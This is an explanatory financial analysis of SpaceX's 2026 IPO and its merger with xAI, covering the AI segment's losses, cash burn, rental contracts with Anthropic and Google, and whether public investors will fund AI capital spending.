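# xAI's losses and the 2026 SpaceX IPO as a test of how much AI cash burn public investors will accept

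## How the SpaceX listing came to be called a test of AI spending

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 12 June 2026. Its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the general public, raised $75 billion and was the largest ever at the time. Four months earlier, SpaceX had bought xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses together made an operating profit. xAI lost billions of dollars a year and was spending billions more on data centres, so anyone who bought SpaceX shares was also paying for xAI's losses and data centres.

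That drew attention to the listing from well beyond the space industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, were also preparing to go public, and both were burning cash. Private investors had funded companies like these for years, but it was unclear how far public shareholders would do the same. Journalists and analysts began to call the SpaceX listing a test of public investors' tolerance, meaning their willingness to supply money, or to hold shares at a given price, while a company burns cash on AI.

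### From the merger to the July slump

Musk announced SpaceX's purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. A figure of $125 billion for xAI also circulates, but it is inconsistent with the $1.25 trillion total. Both values were above the latest private valuations, which The News gave as $800 billion for SpaceX and $230 billion for xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two companies as under common control, so Musk's companies agreed the $250 billion price between themselves.

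xAI's owners took their payment almost entirely in stock. Each xAI share bought 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, as Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reported, though some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead, a detail in GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. If the two options were worth the same, a SpaceX share was worth about $527 in February. SpaceX split each share into five in May, which brings the figure down to about $105. It's a useful number to keep, because it is roughly what the merger terms assumed a SpaceX share to be worth once xAI was inside the company.

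SpaceX was already planning an IPO at the time of the merger. It filed confidentially on 1 April and published its prospectus on 20 May, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) recorded. A prospectus, or S-1, is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX had restated its earlier accounts as if it had always owned xAI and X, and on that basis reported a net loss of $4.9 billion for 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion.

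SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) set the offer price, which buyers paid for shares before trading began, at $135. The shares closed 19% higher on their first day. They peaked at $225.64 on 16 June, which The Next Web's *SpaceX shares slide again as the post-IPO rally keeps unwinding* attributed partly to the small number of shares available to trade, and then slid for weeks. On 15 July they fell below the offer price for the first time, reaching $132.28 before closing at $135.27, according to Reuters' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time* (2026). They first closed below the offer price the next day, at $131.11, according to Redmond's *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch*.

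The timing embarrassed the banks. Tully points out in *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* (2026) that more than a dozen of them had published price targets only days before, nearly all bullish. On 31 July the shares closed at $108.37 (Axios, *SpaceX is testing market gravity*, 2026), almost exactly the value the merger terms had given them in February.

### Who called it a test, and of what

The clearest statement of the idea came late, on 27 July, when the shares were already well below the offer price. *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants*, an article by the market research firm EMARKETER, describes the SpaceX debut as "the first major test" of whether investors will keep funding AI companies that burn billions while profits remain distant.

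Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the firm, called the merger a "double-edged sword" for xAI. It gave xAI access to SpaceX's resources and clout, but Bourne said it also made xAI part of "SpaceX's lack of profitability story". That second point gets the source of the losses backwards, because they came with xAI. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of the prospectus, reports a 2025 operating loss of $2.6 billion for the whole group and $6.4 billion for the AI segment, which includes xAI. The rest of SpaceX made an operating profit.

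Bourne's colleague Nate Elliott said the AI companies were heading for the stock market because they are "burning money at an unconscionable rate" and need new sources of capital. OpenAI in particular had already tapped every private source it could find, which left the public markets. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, which, according to the same article, filed for its IPO less than 72 hours after closing a very large private funding round. A company that can still raise money privately can wait out a bad spell in the stock market, so a delay in its listing would be better evidence about the price on offer than about whether the money exists.

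EMARKETER's article covers the result of the test so far in one sentence, which says that analysts think the shares' strong opening and sharp fall have dampened expectations of the wave of IPOs many had predicted for 2026. The article names no company that had changed its plans. Venture investor Songyi Yoon suggests that sentiment might turn because public investors care more about profits than early backers do, who buy into the promise of a new technology.

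Elliott also gave a reason to doubt the headline, saying that most of the big companies in the AI race "are not AI businesses". The article puts AI at about a sixth of SpaceX, which is right for revenue but much too low for spending. On the prospectus figures, the AI segment took 61% of SpaceX's long-term investment in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX shareholders were therefore exposed to far more AI spending than AI revenue, though Starlink, the company's profitable satellite internet business, helped cover the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business, and investors who accepted xAI's losses inside SpaceX might not accept the same losses in a company that only does AI.

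People had been talking of a test for almost six months by then, and had meant different things by it. In February, Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* called the merger and the likely IPO the "ultimate test" of Musk's ability to captivate investors with far-out promises. On 11 June, Dina (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, described a "stress test" for the two AI labs next in line to list and for a venture capital industry that had gone years without a large payout. Only 23 venture-backed technology firms had gone public in the US in 2025, down from 77 four years earlier. On 13 June, Tully (2026), in *How Elon Musk rewrote SpaceX’s story*, described a "crucial test" of whether the world would accept Musk's new vision of SpaceX as an AI company.

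Faith in Musk and demand for huge listings can support a share price even when investors are unwilling to accept AI losses. Michael Sobel of Scenic Management, whom Axios quoted in February, said investors would be "super stoked" about an IPO of SpaceX alone and mostly trusted Musk, but the addition of xAI made them hesitate.

Tully wrote that a big jump above $135 would be a strong endorsement, and that a sharp fall would mean investors didn't believe the promises. By that rule the listing passed on 12 June and failed five weeks later, although SpaceX had published no new quarterly accounts in between. A result that changes so quickly probably doesn't measure investors' opinion of AI losses. Reena Aggarwal, an IPO specialist at Georgetown University, gave a better explanation in the same article. She said that the debut reflected "supply and demand for its shares" and not the fundamentals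 of the business.

### Losses, cash and shares in a made-up company

The accounting terms are easier to follow with small numbers. Suppose a company called Acme rents out computing power. In its first year, customers pay it $100 million. Wages, electricity and other bills come to $80 million. Acme also buys $300 million of chips, which should last five years.

The $300 million is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Accountants spread it over the life of the chips, charging $60 million a year against profit as depreciation. Acme's result is then 100 − 80 − 60, an operating loss of $40 million. An operating loss counts revenue and running costs, including depreciation, but leaves out interest, tax and investment gains. Acme's cash fell by far more, because the business brought in $20 million and the chips cost $300 million.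 The $280 million difference is the cash burn.

So a company that builds quickly can report a modest loss while spending far more cash, and the loss grows later. If Acme buys the same quantity of chips again next year, its depreciation doubles to $120 million. Companies also often quote adjusted EBITDA, a profit measure they define themselves that leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and other items such as share-based pay. By that measure, Acme made $20 million.

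SpaceX's figures are similar. In 2025, the AI segment's capital spending was about twice its operating loss. The group's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

Now Acme goes public to pay for its chips. It sells 4 million shares at $75 each, which raises $300 million. There are 100 million shares after the sale, so the whole company is valued at $7.5 billion at that price. The 4 million shares are the free float, the shares that outside investors can trade. The founders and early backers hold the other 96 million and have signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, such as six months.

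If investors want 6 million shares and only 4 million are available, the price rises, and so does the paper value of all 100 million. Six months later, the backers can sell. If they put 10 million shares on the market, the price may well drop even if nobody has changed their mind about the chips.

SpaceX sold about 4% of its shares in the IPO, so the made-up company is similar. Musk agreed not to sell for 366 days, and most other holders agreed to wait 180 days, with early releases in stages. Under the prospectus timetable, the first stage could free up to 911.5 million shares, compared with the 555.6 million sold in the IPO.

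### Three questions with answers

"Will investors tolerate AI cash burn?" is too vague to score, but it breaks down into three narrower questions, and a pass and a fail can be defined in advance for each.

The test is whether investors will supply the money. It is passed if SpaceX can sell the shares it offers and later raise more from shareholders or lenders when it needs to, and if the AI companies that list after it can sell their shares too. A reduced offering, a bond issue without enough buyers, or a listing postponed for lack of demand would be a fail. Raising $75 billion is easier than it sounds, because SpaceX had to sell only a small part of the company. Buyers also could not choose what they were funding, so an investor who wanted only Starlink had to pay for the data centres too. The prospectus lists AI computing first among the uses of the money, ahead of rockets and satellites.

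The share price matters because it determines how many shares a company must sell to fund its next round of spending. If the price halves, the company must sell twice as many shares to buy the same chips, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. For SpaceX the obvious yardstick is the $135 offer price, but a price set by trading in only 4% of the shares is a poor guide to what investors in general think. A fair test has to wait until the 180-day lock-ups expire in December. SpaceX would pass if its shares were then at or above $135, after allowing for how technology shares as a whole had moved.

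Anything below that is a fail, though only a mild one if the shares stay above about $105, because investors would still be funding the company, at a discount to what the IPO buyers paid. Below $105, the market would value a share of the merged company at less than the merger terms did. The result won't be final even in December, because holders of about 60% of the shares, including Musk, accepted restrictions that run into 2027. Early falls can also reverse. Facebook lost nearly half its value in the three months after its 2012 IPO and didn't get back above its offer price until July 2013 (Miami Herald, 2026).

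The test closest to EMARKETER's question is whether investors mark the shares down when AI spending rises, and it is also the hardest of the three to interpret. SpaceX would pass if its shares kept pace with the rest of the market after a rise in reported or planned AI capex. It would fail if they dropped on such news and nothing else that day could explain the drop. One episode would be weak evidence either way, but the same reaction over several quarters would be much stronger evidence.

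The July fall in SpaceX's shares can't show how investors judged its AI spending, because other factors could also have contributed. Outlook Business listed AI spending, valuation and the end of lock-ups as worries that investors held at the same time. Redmond noted that SpaceX had also just called off a Starship rocket launch when the shares lost more than 5% on 17 July. The first big release of locked-up shares was tied to the first quarterly results, so the market was due to get new figures on AI spending, and possibly a large number of shares becoming available to sell, in the same week of August.

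## What xAI was losing before the listing

Buyers of SpaceX shares could look up how much xAI was losing. The group as a whole reported a net loss of $4.9 billion for 2025 but adjusted EBITDA of plus $6.6 billion, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Those results looked fairly mild, but the AI segment's looked much worse. These figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus filed on 3 June.

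| AI segment, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.96 | 2.62 | 3.20 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Operating loss | 3.97 | 1.56 | 6.36 | 0.94 | 2.47 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 1.18 | 1.68 | 3.57 | 0.77 | 1.49 |
| Capital expenditure | 0.46 | 5.63 | 12.73 | 2.57 | 7.72 |

The operating loss quadrupled in 2025. For every dollar of revenue, the segment had about three dollars of costs, and capex came on top of that. In the first quarter of 2026, capex alone was more than nine times revenue. (Wikipedia's article on the IPO gives the 2025 AI loss as $3.2 billion. That is wrong, and it matches the segment's revenue.)

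### Why the accounts go back before the merger

Unusually, SpaceX's restated accounts for 2025 include xAI, although the merger came later. A company that buys a business from an unrelated owner counts that business's revenue and losses only from the day of the purchase. It also records the assets at their current value and lists anything it paid above that on its balance sheet as goodwill.

Because Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X, accountants treat their mergers as a reorganization of companies already under common control, not as ordinary acquisitions. SpaceX therefore combined the past results of all three and removed the transactions between them. The $4.9 billion net loss for 2025 comes from this calculation, and no company reported it at the time.

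This treatment also keeps the $250 billion merger price out of the accounts. xAI's assets stayed at their old book values, and SpaceX recorded no new goodwill. If the price was too high, there will be no merger goodwill to write down, and the evidence will have to come from SpaceX's share price.

Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) reported that the combined company had a $41.3 billion accumulated deficit (the running total of past profits and losses) at the end of March. This total overstates the cost of AI, because $28.8 billion of it had built up by the end of 2022 and xAI only began operations in March 2023.

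### What the AI segment contained

In 2025 the AI segment was mostly a social network with a very expensive AI laboratory attached. Advertising on X brought in $1.84 billion of the segment's $3.2 billion in revenue. The other $1.36 billion came from X subscriptions, Grok subscriptions, licences to use X's data and fees from developers who build on Grok. At the end of the year, X had about 4.1 million paying subscribers and Grok had 0.9 million. Grok's number roughly doubled to 1.9 million by the end of March.

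The segment's costs came to $9.56 billion in 2025:

- Research and development cost $5.06 billion. This is mainly the training of Grok, and it includes researchers' pay, rented cloud computing and depreciation on xAI's own chips.
- Running the services cost $2.18 billion, including payments to people who post popular content on X.
- Sales and administration cost $1.83 billion, including content moderation and lawyers.
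- Restructuring cost $0.49 billion, most or all of it to settle with former Twitter employees over the job cuts that began in 2022.

"xAI's losses" include more than the cost of building AI models. SpaceX doesn't publish separate accounts for xAI and X, so outsiders can't split the loss exactly, but the trend allows a reasonable estimate.

Nearly all of the 2023 loss of almost $4 billion came from a $3.78 billion write-down of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the network X, and had very little to do with AI. Without write-downs and restructuring, the segment roughly broke even in 2023, lost $1.3 billion in 2024 and lost $5.9 billion in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, annual research and development spending rose from $0.19 billion to $5.06 billion, an increase equal to about four-fifths of the decline in the segment's results. Because the segment includes X, its total loss doesn't show how much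 AI alone lost, but the growth in the loss came mostly from AI.

The segment's operating loss also excludes interest. SpaceX as a whole paid or accrued $1.9 billion of interest in 2025, and nearly all its debt at the end of that year had come from X and xAI, including about $12.5 billion left over from Musk's purchase of Twitter. If most of the interest belongs with the AI segment, its loss before tax was roughly $8 billion.

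The group's net loss in early 2026 made its operations look worse than they were. SpaceX lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter, but $1.5 billion of that was the one-off cost of paying off old X and xAI debts early with a new bridge loan. Another $0.3 billion came from a fall in the value of its bitcoin.

### From a $4.9 billion loss to a $14 billion cash burn

SpaceX had to cover the cash burn from its reserves or with money from investors and lenders. Calculating the burn from the prospectus takes a few steps.

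| SpaceX group, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net loss | −4.94 |
| Add back depreciation and amortisation | +6.70 |
| Add back pay in shares | +1.95 |
| Add the increase in customers' advance payments | +1.93 |
| Other adjustments | +1.15 |
| **Cash from operations** | **6.79** |
| Subtract capital expenditure | −20.74 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−13.95** |

Depreciation and share-based pay reduce profit without using cash that year, so they are added back to calculate operating cash flow. Advance payments are also added, because SpaceX receives the cash before it can count it as revenue. After these adjustments, operations brought in $6.8 billion, but capital expenditure was three times as much.

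The burn was nearly three times the net loss, mainly for the same reason as at Acme. The net loss included $6.7 billion of depreciation and amortisation, mostly on equipment that SpaceX and xAI had bought over several years, whereas the burn included the full $20.7 billion they paid for equipment in 2025. Adjusted EBITDA excluded both, so SpaceX could report a positive $6.6 billion on that measure in a year when it burned $14 billion.

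Even $14 billion understates what SpaceX was committing. Its unpaid bills for equipment rose from $2.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $7.1 billion at the end of 2025, and to $10.6 billion by the end of March. SpaceX also acquired $2.7 billion of equipment in the first quarter through financing deals that were not included in its capex.

Cash burn accelerated sharply in 2026. In the first three months, operations generated $1.05 billion and capital expenditure was $10.11 billion, leaving a burn of $9.1 billion, about two-thirds of the total for all of 2025.

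The $8.9 billion fall in SpaceX's cash that Morningstar reported for the same quarter is close to the cash burn mostly by coincidence. SpaceX moved $7.8 billion of its cash into short-term securities, which it could sell if it needed the money. Cash and securities together fell by only $1.1 billion, because new loans and share sales covered nearly all of the burn.

In 2025, too, SpaceX and xAI raised $18.8 billion by selling shares privately and $16.1 billion from loans and other financing, so the group's cash more than doubled even though it burned $14 billion. Private investors and lenders had therefore shown that they would fund spending on this scale before SpaceX sought money from the public in the IPO.

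### How much of the bill Starlink paid

Most of SpaceX outside AI was Starlink, which brought in 61% of group revenue in 2025 and made a large profit. Rockets and spacecraft brought in 22% and made a loss. EMARKETER's article, which put AI at about a sixth of SpaceX, missed this difference by treating the rest of the company as rockets.

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz wrote in an analysis of the filing that "Starlink funds the enterprise". Measured by operating profit, that is partly true. Starlink made $4.42 billion in 2025. After covering the rocket business's $0.66 billion loss, that left $3.77 billion, enough to cover about 59% of the AI segment's operating loss.

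In cash, the claim mostly falls apart. SpaceX doesn't publish cash flow for each business, but adjusted EBITDA minus capex gives a rough idea.

| 2025, $ billion | Starlink | Rockets and spacecraft | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.39 | 4.09 | 3.20 |
| Operating result | +4.42 | −0.66 | −6.36 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | +7.17 | +0.65 | −1.24 |
| Capital expenditure | 4.18 | 3.83 | 12.73 |
| Adjusted EBITDA minus capex | +2.99 | −3.18 | −13.96 |

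Starlink had about $3 billion left after its own investment, but the rocket business used all of it, largely because of Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX is developing. So the AI segment's shortfall about equaled the whole group's cash burn.

This estimate leaves out customers' advance payments, which came mainly to Starlink and the rocket business, and interest, which fell mainly on xAI's side. Assigning both to the right businesses would give Starlink and the rockets a combined surplus of a little under $2 billion and push the AI cash burn above $15 billion. On that basis, Starlink might have paid for a tenth or slightly more of xAI's cash needs. Outside investors and lenders paid for the rest.

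So SpaceX was more comparable to OpenAI and Anthropic than it first appears, because it had to raise money for its data centres much as a pure AI company would. Starlink's profits may have reassured lenders and shareholders, but it generated far too little spare cash to pay for the data centres.

In the first quarter of 2026, Starlink's operating profit rose $155 million from a year earlier, but the AI segment's operating loss grew by $1.53 billion, widening the gap between them. Starlink had doubled its subscribers to 10.3 million, but the average subscriber paid $66 a month, down from $86, as it expanded abroad and added cheaper plans.

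### Losses already on the way

By the time of the IPO, much of the AI segment's capex had not yet been recorded as depreciation. SpaceX spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over five to six years. It owned $22.7 billion of this equipment, at cost, at the end of 2025, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. Most of the increase was for AI.

Spreading $22.7 billion over five or six years gives depreciation of roughly $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a year, excluding anything bought in 2026. The AI segment's total depreciation and amortisation in 2025 was $3.6 billion, of which up to $0.8 billion was for intangible assets such as Twitter's brand and user base. By the first quarter of 2026, the total had reached an annual rate of $6 billion.

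These estimates depend on the chips staying useful for as long as SpaceX assumes. If the equipment lasted only four years, the annual cost would be about $5.7 billion. Nobody knows yet how long today's AI chips will stay useful, and a shorter life than SpaceX assumes would mean the 2025 loss was understated.

Depreciation on AI chips used for research and development was $908 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase accounts for about 60% of the rise in the segment's operating loss.

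Buying chips instead of renting them also changes when the cost reduces reported profit. If xAI rents computing power from a cloud company, the whole bill counts against profit straight away, whereas the cost of chips it buys is spread over several years. A company that moves from renting to buying can therefore report a smaller loss for a while even as it burns more cash. xAI was renting and buying a lot of computing power in 2025.

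SpaceX told investors to expect a "multi-year investment horizon" before its new data centres produced lasting positive adjusted EBITDA for the AI segment. That is a low bar, since adjusted EBITDA ignores the cost of the chips. SpaceX also said research and development spending would grow faster than the segment's revenue. It set these warnings against an estimated total market of $28.5 trillion, 93% of it in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

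SpaceX said it could cut spending on data centres if it needed less capacity than expected, and move the money to its other businesses. That would reduce the cash burn quickly but do little for the reported losses, because depreciation on chips already in place would continue for years. To shrink those losses, SpaceX had to earn more from the data centres. In May it signed a contract to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, but the accounts that IPO buyers saw included none of that revenue.

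## How the losses narrowed while the spending grew

SpaceX first reported rent from Anthropic on 4 August, in its results for April to June. The AI segment's operating loss was half the previous quarter's. In the third quarter, which SpaceX reported on 20 October, the segment made an operating profit of $431 million. Its quarterly capital spending had more than doubled since the start of the year.

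| $ billion | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| AI operating result | −2.47 | −1.26 | +0.43 |
| AI capital expenditure | 7.72 | 15.83 | 16.44 |
| Group revenue | 4.69 | 7.81 | 14.58 |
| Group operating result | −1.94 | −0.14 | +2.79 |
| Group net result | −4.28 | −0.54 | +4.40 |
| Group capital expenditure | 10.11 | 18.37 | 19.59 |
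| Group cash burn | 9.1 | 16.0 | about 13 (estimate) |

The figures up to June come from SpaceX's second-quarter results release (2026), and most of the later ones come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Posts $4.4 Billion Profit as Capital Spending Exceeds Revenue* (2026). The last cash burn figure is an estimate. It adds depreciation and share-based pay, at their second-quarter levels, to the third-quarter operating profit, which gives about $6.5 billion of cash from operations, against $19.6 billion of capex. Depreciation has probably risen since the second quarter, which would make the true burn smaller. But the same method would have understated the second-quarter burn by about $1 billion, so the two errors would at least partly offset each other.

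AI capex jumped in the second quarter but rose only 4% in the third, when AI revenue almost tripled. Capex went from more than nine times the segment's revenue in the first quarter to a little over twice in the third.

AI still accounted for nearly all of the cash burn. In the second quarter, Starlink's adjusted EBITDA exceeded its capex by $1.2 billion, but the rocket business used all of that surplus, as it had in 2025, leaving none for AI. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) called Starlink "the cash machine funding everything else", but that was untrue both at the time of the prospectus and in August.

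### Why the net profit was larger than the operating profit

SpaceX's three businesses together made $2.8 billion in the third quarter, but the company reported a net profit of $4.4 billion. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit as Revenue Jumps 161%* (2026) lists most of the items behind the difference. The remainder is interest expense, which is close to the $0.63 billion SpaceX reported for the second quarter.

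| SpaceX group, July–September 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating profit | 2.79 |
| Interest income | +0.87 |
| Other income | +1.03 |
| Interest expense | −0.68 |
| Tax benefit | +0.39 |
| **Net profit** | **4.40** |

SpaceX held $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, most of it from the IPO and a $25 billion bond issue later that month. Interest on that money equalled about a fifth of the net profit, and it will shrink as SpaceX spends the money on data centres.

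The "other income" is also a poor guide to how well the business is doing or to its future profits, because it swung by almost $3 billion in six months. In the first quarter, the same line of the accounts showed a loss of about $1.9 billion.

Operating profit is the better measure, and most of it came from Starlink. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, puts the satellite business at $2.37 billion, or 85% of the total. The AI segment, which SpaceX had renamed "Super Intelligence" by then, made 15% of the operating profit and took 84% of the capex. (Gerut also gives the group's net loss a year earlier as $5.5 billion. It was $1.05 billion.)

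### How rent turned the AI segment around

Most of the cost of a data centre is fixed once it is built. Acme's chips, from the earlier example, cost it $60 million a year in depreciation whether or not anyone uses them. If half sit idle and another company rents that half for $50 million, Acme pays a bit more for electricity and keeps nearly all the rent as profit.

At the end of March, SpaceX had data centres with a capacity of 1 gigawatt, measured by the electricity they can draw, and xAI had been losing money on them. SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic in May, and Google signed a contract in June.

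AI revenue rose by $1.74 billion from the first quarter to the second, and $1.6 billion of that came from the new computing contracts. The direct cost of running the segment's services rose by only $0.65 billion, and research and development spending fell by $0.2 billion. Part of that fall may reflect a change in accounting category, because depreciation on a chip counts as research while the chip trains Grok and as a cost of sales once a customer rents it.

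xAI's original business did not improve much. Advertising revenue, at $367 million, was 14% lower than a year earlier. Subscriptions, data licences and developer fees grew to roughly $0.6 billion, from $0.48 billion in the first quarter. Without the rent, the segment would have lost between $2.2 billion and $2.9 billion, depending on how much of the extra cost came from serving the new customers. The first-quarter loss was $2.5 billion, so the losses on Grok and X had barely changed, if at all.

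The segment's adjusted EBITDA turned positive in the second quarter, at $1.15 billion, although SpaceX had warned in its prospectus that a lasting profit on that measure was years away. The positive quarter came within weeks of the IPO because SpaceX had found a quicker way to earn money from its chips than selling Grok.

A Reuters report on the October results, published by KSL as *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), described SpaceX's AI business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's. It named the startup Reflection AI as a third tenant and noted that the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had so far overshadowed Grok. Two of those three competitors were also tenants, and their payments were now helping to cover xAI's costs.

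### Who pays the rent, and how firmly

Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029. Both contracts reportedly allow termination on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX's accounts suggest that only a small part of the headline value is firm. Google's contract would be worth about $30 billion if it ran for all 33 months. But SpaceX put the "contracted sales" from all its new computing agreements at $14.1 billion, because it counts only the period in which neither SpaceX nor the customer can cancel the agreement. That total includes the rent SpaceX had already earned by the end of June. About $12.5 billion was still to come, less than the AI segment's capex for the second quarter.

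The rent also came from very few customers. One of them, listed as "Customer B" in SpaceX's filing, accounted for 19.5% of the company's total revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web. That is $1.52 billion, or nearly all of the $1.6 billion from the new contracts. The Next Web inferred that the customer was Anthropic, and the timing supports this, since Google's payments were not due to begin until October.

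The dependence on Anthropic probably grew over the summer. If Anthropic paid $1.25 billion in each month of the third quarter, it provided $3.75 billion, about a quarter of SpaceX's revenue and half of the AI segment's. If Anthropic had left and the chips had sat idle, the segment would have lost around $3.3 billion instead of making a $0.4 billion profit.

This makes SpaceX harder to treat as a test case for the listings that followed. Anthropic was also burning cash, and paid its rent partly with money from investors. SpaceX's smaller losses therefore depended on other investors funding Anthropic's losses. If those investors stopped funding Anthropic, SpaceX would lose its biggest AI customer just as its own shareholders were becoming more nervous about AI.

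Short notice periods can also help SpaceX. If computing power becomes scarcer, it can ask for more rent or take the chips back for Grok. If there is a glut, its customers can ask for lower rent or leave. The contracts therefore leave SpaceX more exposed to the market price of computing power than it would be under a fixed three-year lease.

### What Cursor added

AI revenue rose by $5 billion from the second quarter to the third. Anthropic paid rent for all of the third quarter but only part of the second, which accounts for about $2.2 billion of the increase at the reported price. The other $2.8 billion must have come from larger contracts, other tenants, xAI's own products and Cursor, an AI coding tool that SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion.

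SpaceX expected to complete its purchase of Cursor during the third quarter, and Gerut lists the deal among the reasons for the jump in revenue. Unlike xAI, Cursor belonged to unrelated owners, so SpaceX's accounts include its sales only from the day the deal closed. The increase in revenue from the second quarter to the third therefore combines growth in the existing business with the addition of Cursor's sales.

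Cursor's $60 billion price is easy to overlook because it is not capex. It was more than the $48 billion SpaceX paid for equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026, and the cash burn figures above include none of it.

Cursor gives SpaceX an alternative to renting out its chips. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5, which it released in July, alongside Cursor and designed it to be good at coding. If programmers pay enough for the model, SpaceX could earn more by running its own models than by renting the same chips to Anthropic. The third-quarter results are too early to show whether programmers will pay that much.

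### Does the equipment pay for itself in a year?

In August, SpaceX executives, including finance chief Bret Johnsen, responded to investors' worries about the spending by saying that each AI investment would pay for itself within a year.

A payback period is the time equipment takes to earn back its cost, and it depends heavily on whether earnings are counted before or after expenses. Acme's chips cost $300 million and bring in $100 million a year in revenue, so before expenses they pay for themselves in three years. After wages, electricity and other bills, Acme keeps $20 million a year, so payback takes 15 years.

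The Google contract can be used to check the executives' claim. The rent of $920 million a month for 110,000 chips is about $8,400 per chip per month, or $100,000 a year. Suppose SpaceX spends $75,000 per chip on the chip, its networking and its share of the building, and another $10,000 a year to run it. SpaceX then keeps $90,000 a year per chip and recovers the initial $75,000 in ten months. If the installation costs $120,000 instead, payback takes 16 months. These costs are made up, but with them the claim is plausible for a chip that goes straight to a customer paying Google's price.

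Even then, SpaceX depends on the customer staying. The customer can leave on 90 days' notice, so the rent SpaceX can be sure of at any time is about $25,000 per chip, well short of either installation cost.

The claim is much harder to defend for the AI segment as a whole. The most generous calculation assumes that the $15.8 billion of AI capex in the second quarter produced all of the $5 billion rise in revenue in the third. That rise is $20 billion at an annual rate, so payback would take nine or ten months. But some of the extra revenue came from Cursor, and Anthropic's $2.2 billion was probably mostly rent on chips that SpaceX already had. Excluding Anthropic's share alone lengthens the payback to about 17 months, without counting the cost of running the equipment.

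The payback period is far longer when measured by the segment's operating profit before depreciation and share-based pay. The segment spent $58 billion on capex from the start of 2024 to September 2026. In the third quarter, it made roughly $3 billion by that measure, or about $11 billion to $12 billion a year. At that rate, it would take about five years to earn back the spending. SpaceX assumes its servers last five to six years.

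Five years is too pessimistic a forecast, because part of the $58 billion went into data centres that weren't open yet, and the segment's costs include training Grok, which SpaceX could cut back. But shareholders own the whole segment, including the chips that train Grok and earn no rent, so a payback of under a year on the rented chips, even if accurate, doesn't show when shareholders will get their money back.

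### Is it a commodity business?

The Next Web called SpaceX a "neocloud", the industry's name for a company that mainly rents out AI chips. The label is unflattering because anyone with enough money can buy chips and rent them out, so once supply catches up with demand, competition should push rents down towards the cost of providing the service.

Musk strengthened that objection on the August earnings call by saying that SpaceX would build exclusively with Nvidia chips, as Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* reported. Nvidia also sells to SpaceX's competitors, so a customer who leaves can rent much the same hardware elsewhere. In the same article, Melissa Otto, head of Visible Alpha Research at S&P Global, described a wider worry that investments in AI infrastructure will not earn a return in line with the cash they need.

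SpaceX replies that it builds data centres better and faster than anyone else. Musk compared its advantage to the New York Yankees playing a Little League team, and called data centres "a trivial problem" next to reusable rockets. The company's computing capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June, which is some evidence of its speed.

Building quickly is valuable while customers are short of computing power, and SpaceX's speed may explain why Anthropic and Google were willing to rent from a competitor. But speed doesn't make the product different, so if rents fall, SpaceX will have to accept the lower price. Because the notice periods are short, its revenue could fall within months. The critics and the company could both be right if SpaceX earns excellent returns on its chips for a year or two and ordinary ones after that.

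### Capital spending becomes the main worry

In July, EMARKETER had asked whether investors would accept "unprofitable AI giants". Three months later, SpaceX was profitable but was burning about as much cash in a quarter as it had in all of 2025. The size of its capital spending and its expected return now mattered more than the reported loss.

Analysts had badly underestimated that capex. They had expected about $13 billion for the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which attributed the stock's move to the actual figure of $18.4 billion. Before those results, the average forecast was $48.7 billion a year (Fortune, 2026), but SpaceX had spent $48.1 billion by the end of September.

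Their profit forecasts had also been too low. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) found that they sharply raised their estimates of both earnings and capex after the August results. The same data centres were responsible for both the revenue and the spending, so good news about one came with bad news about the other. This makes it hard to isolate investors' view of the spending from any single set of results. In November, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) still led with the capex, although the company had just reported a large profit.

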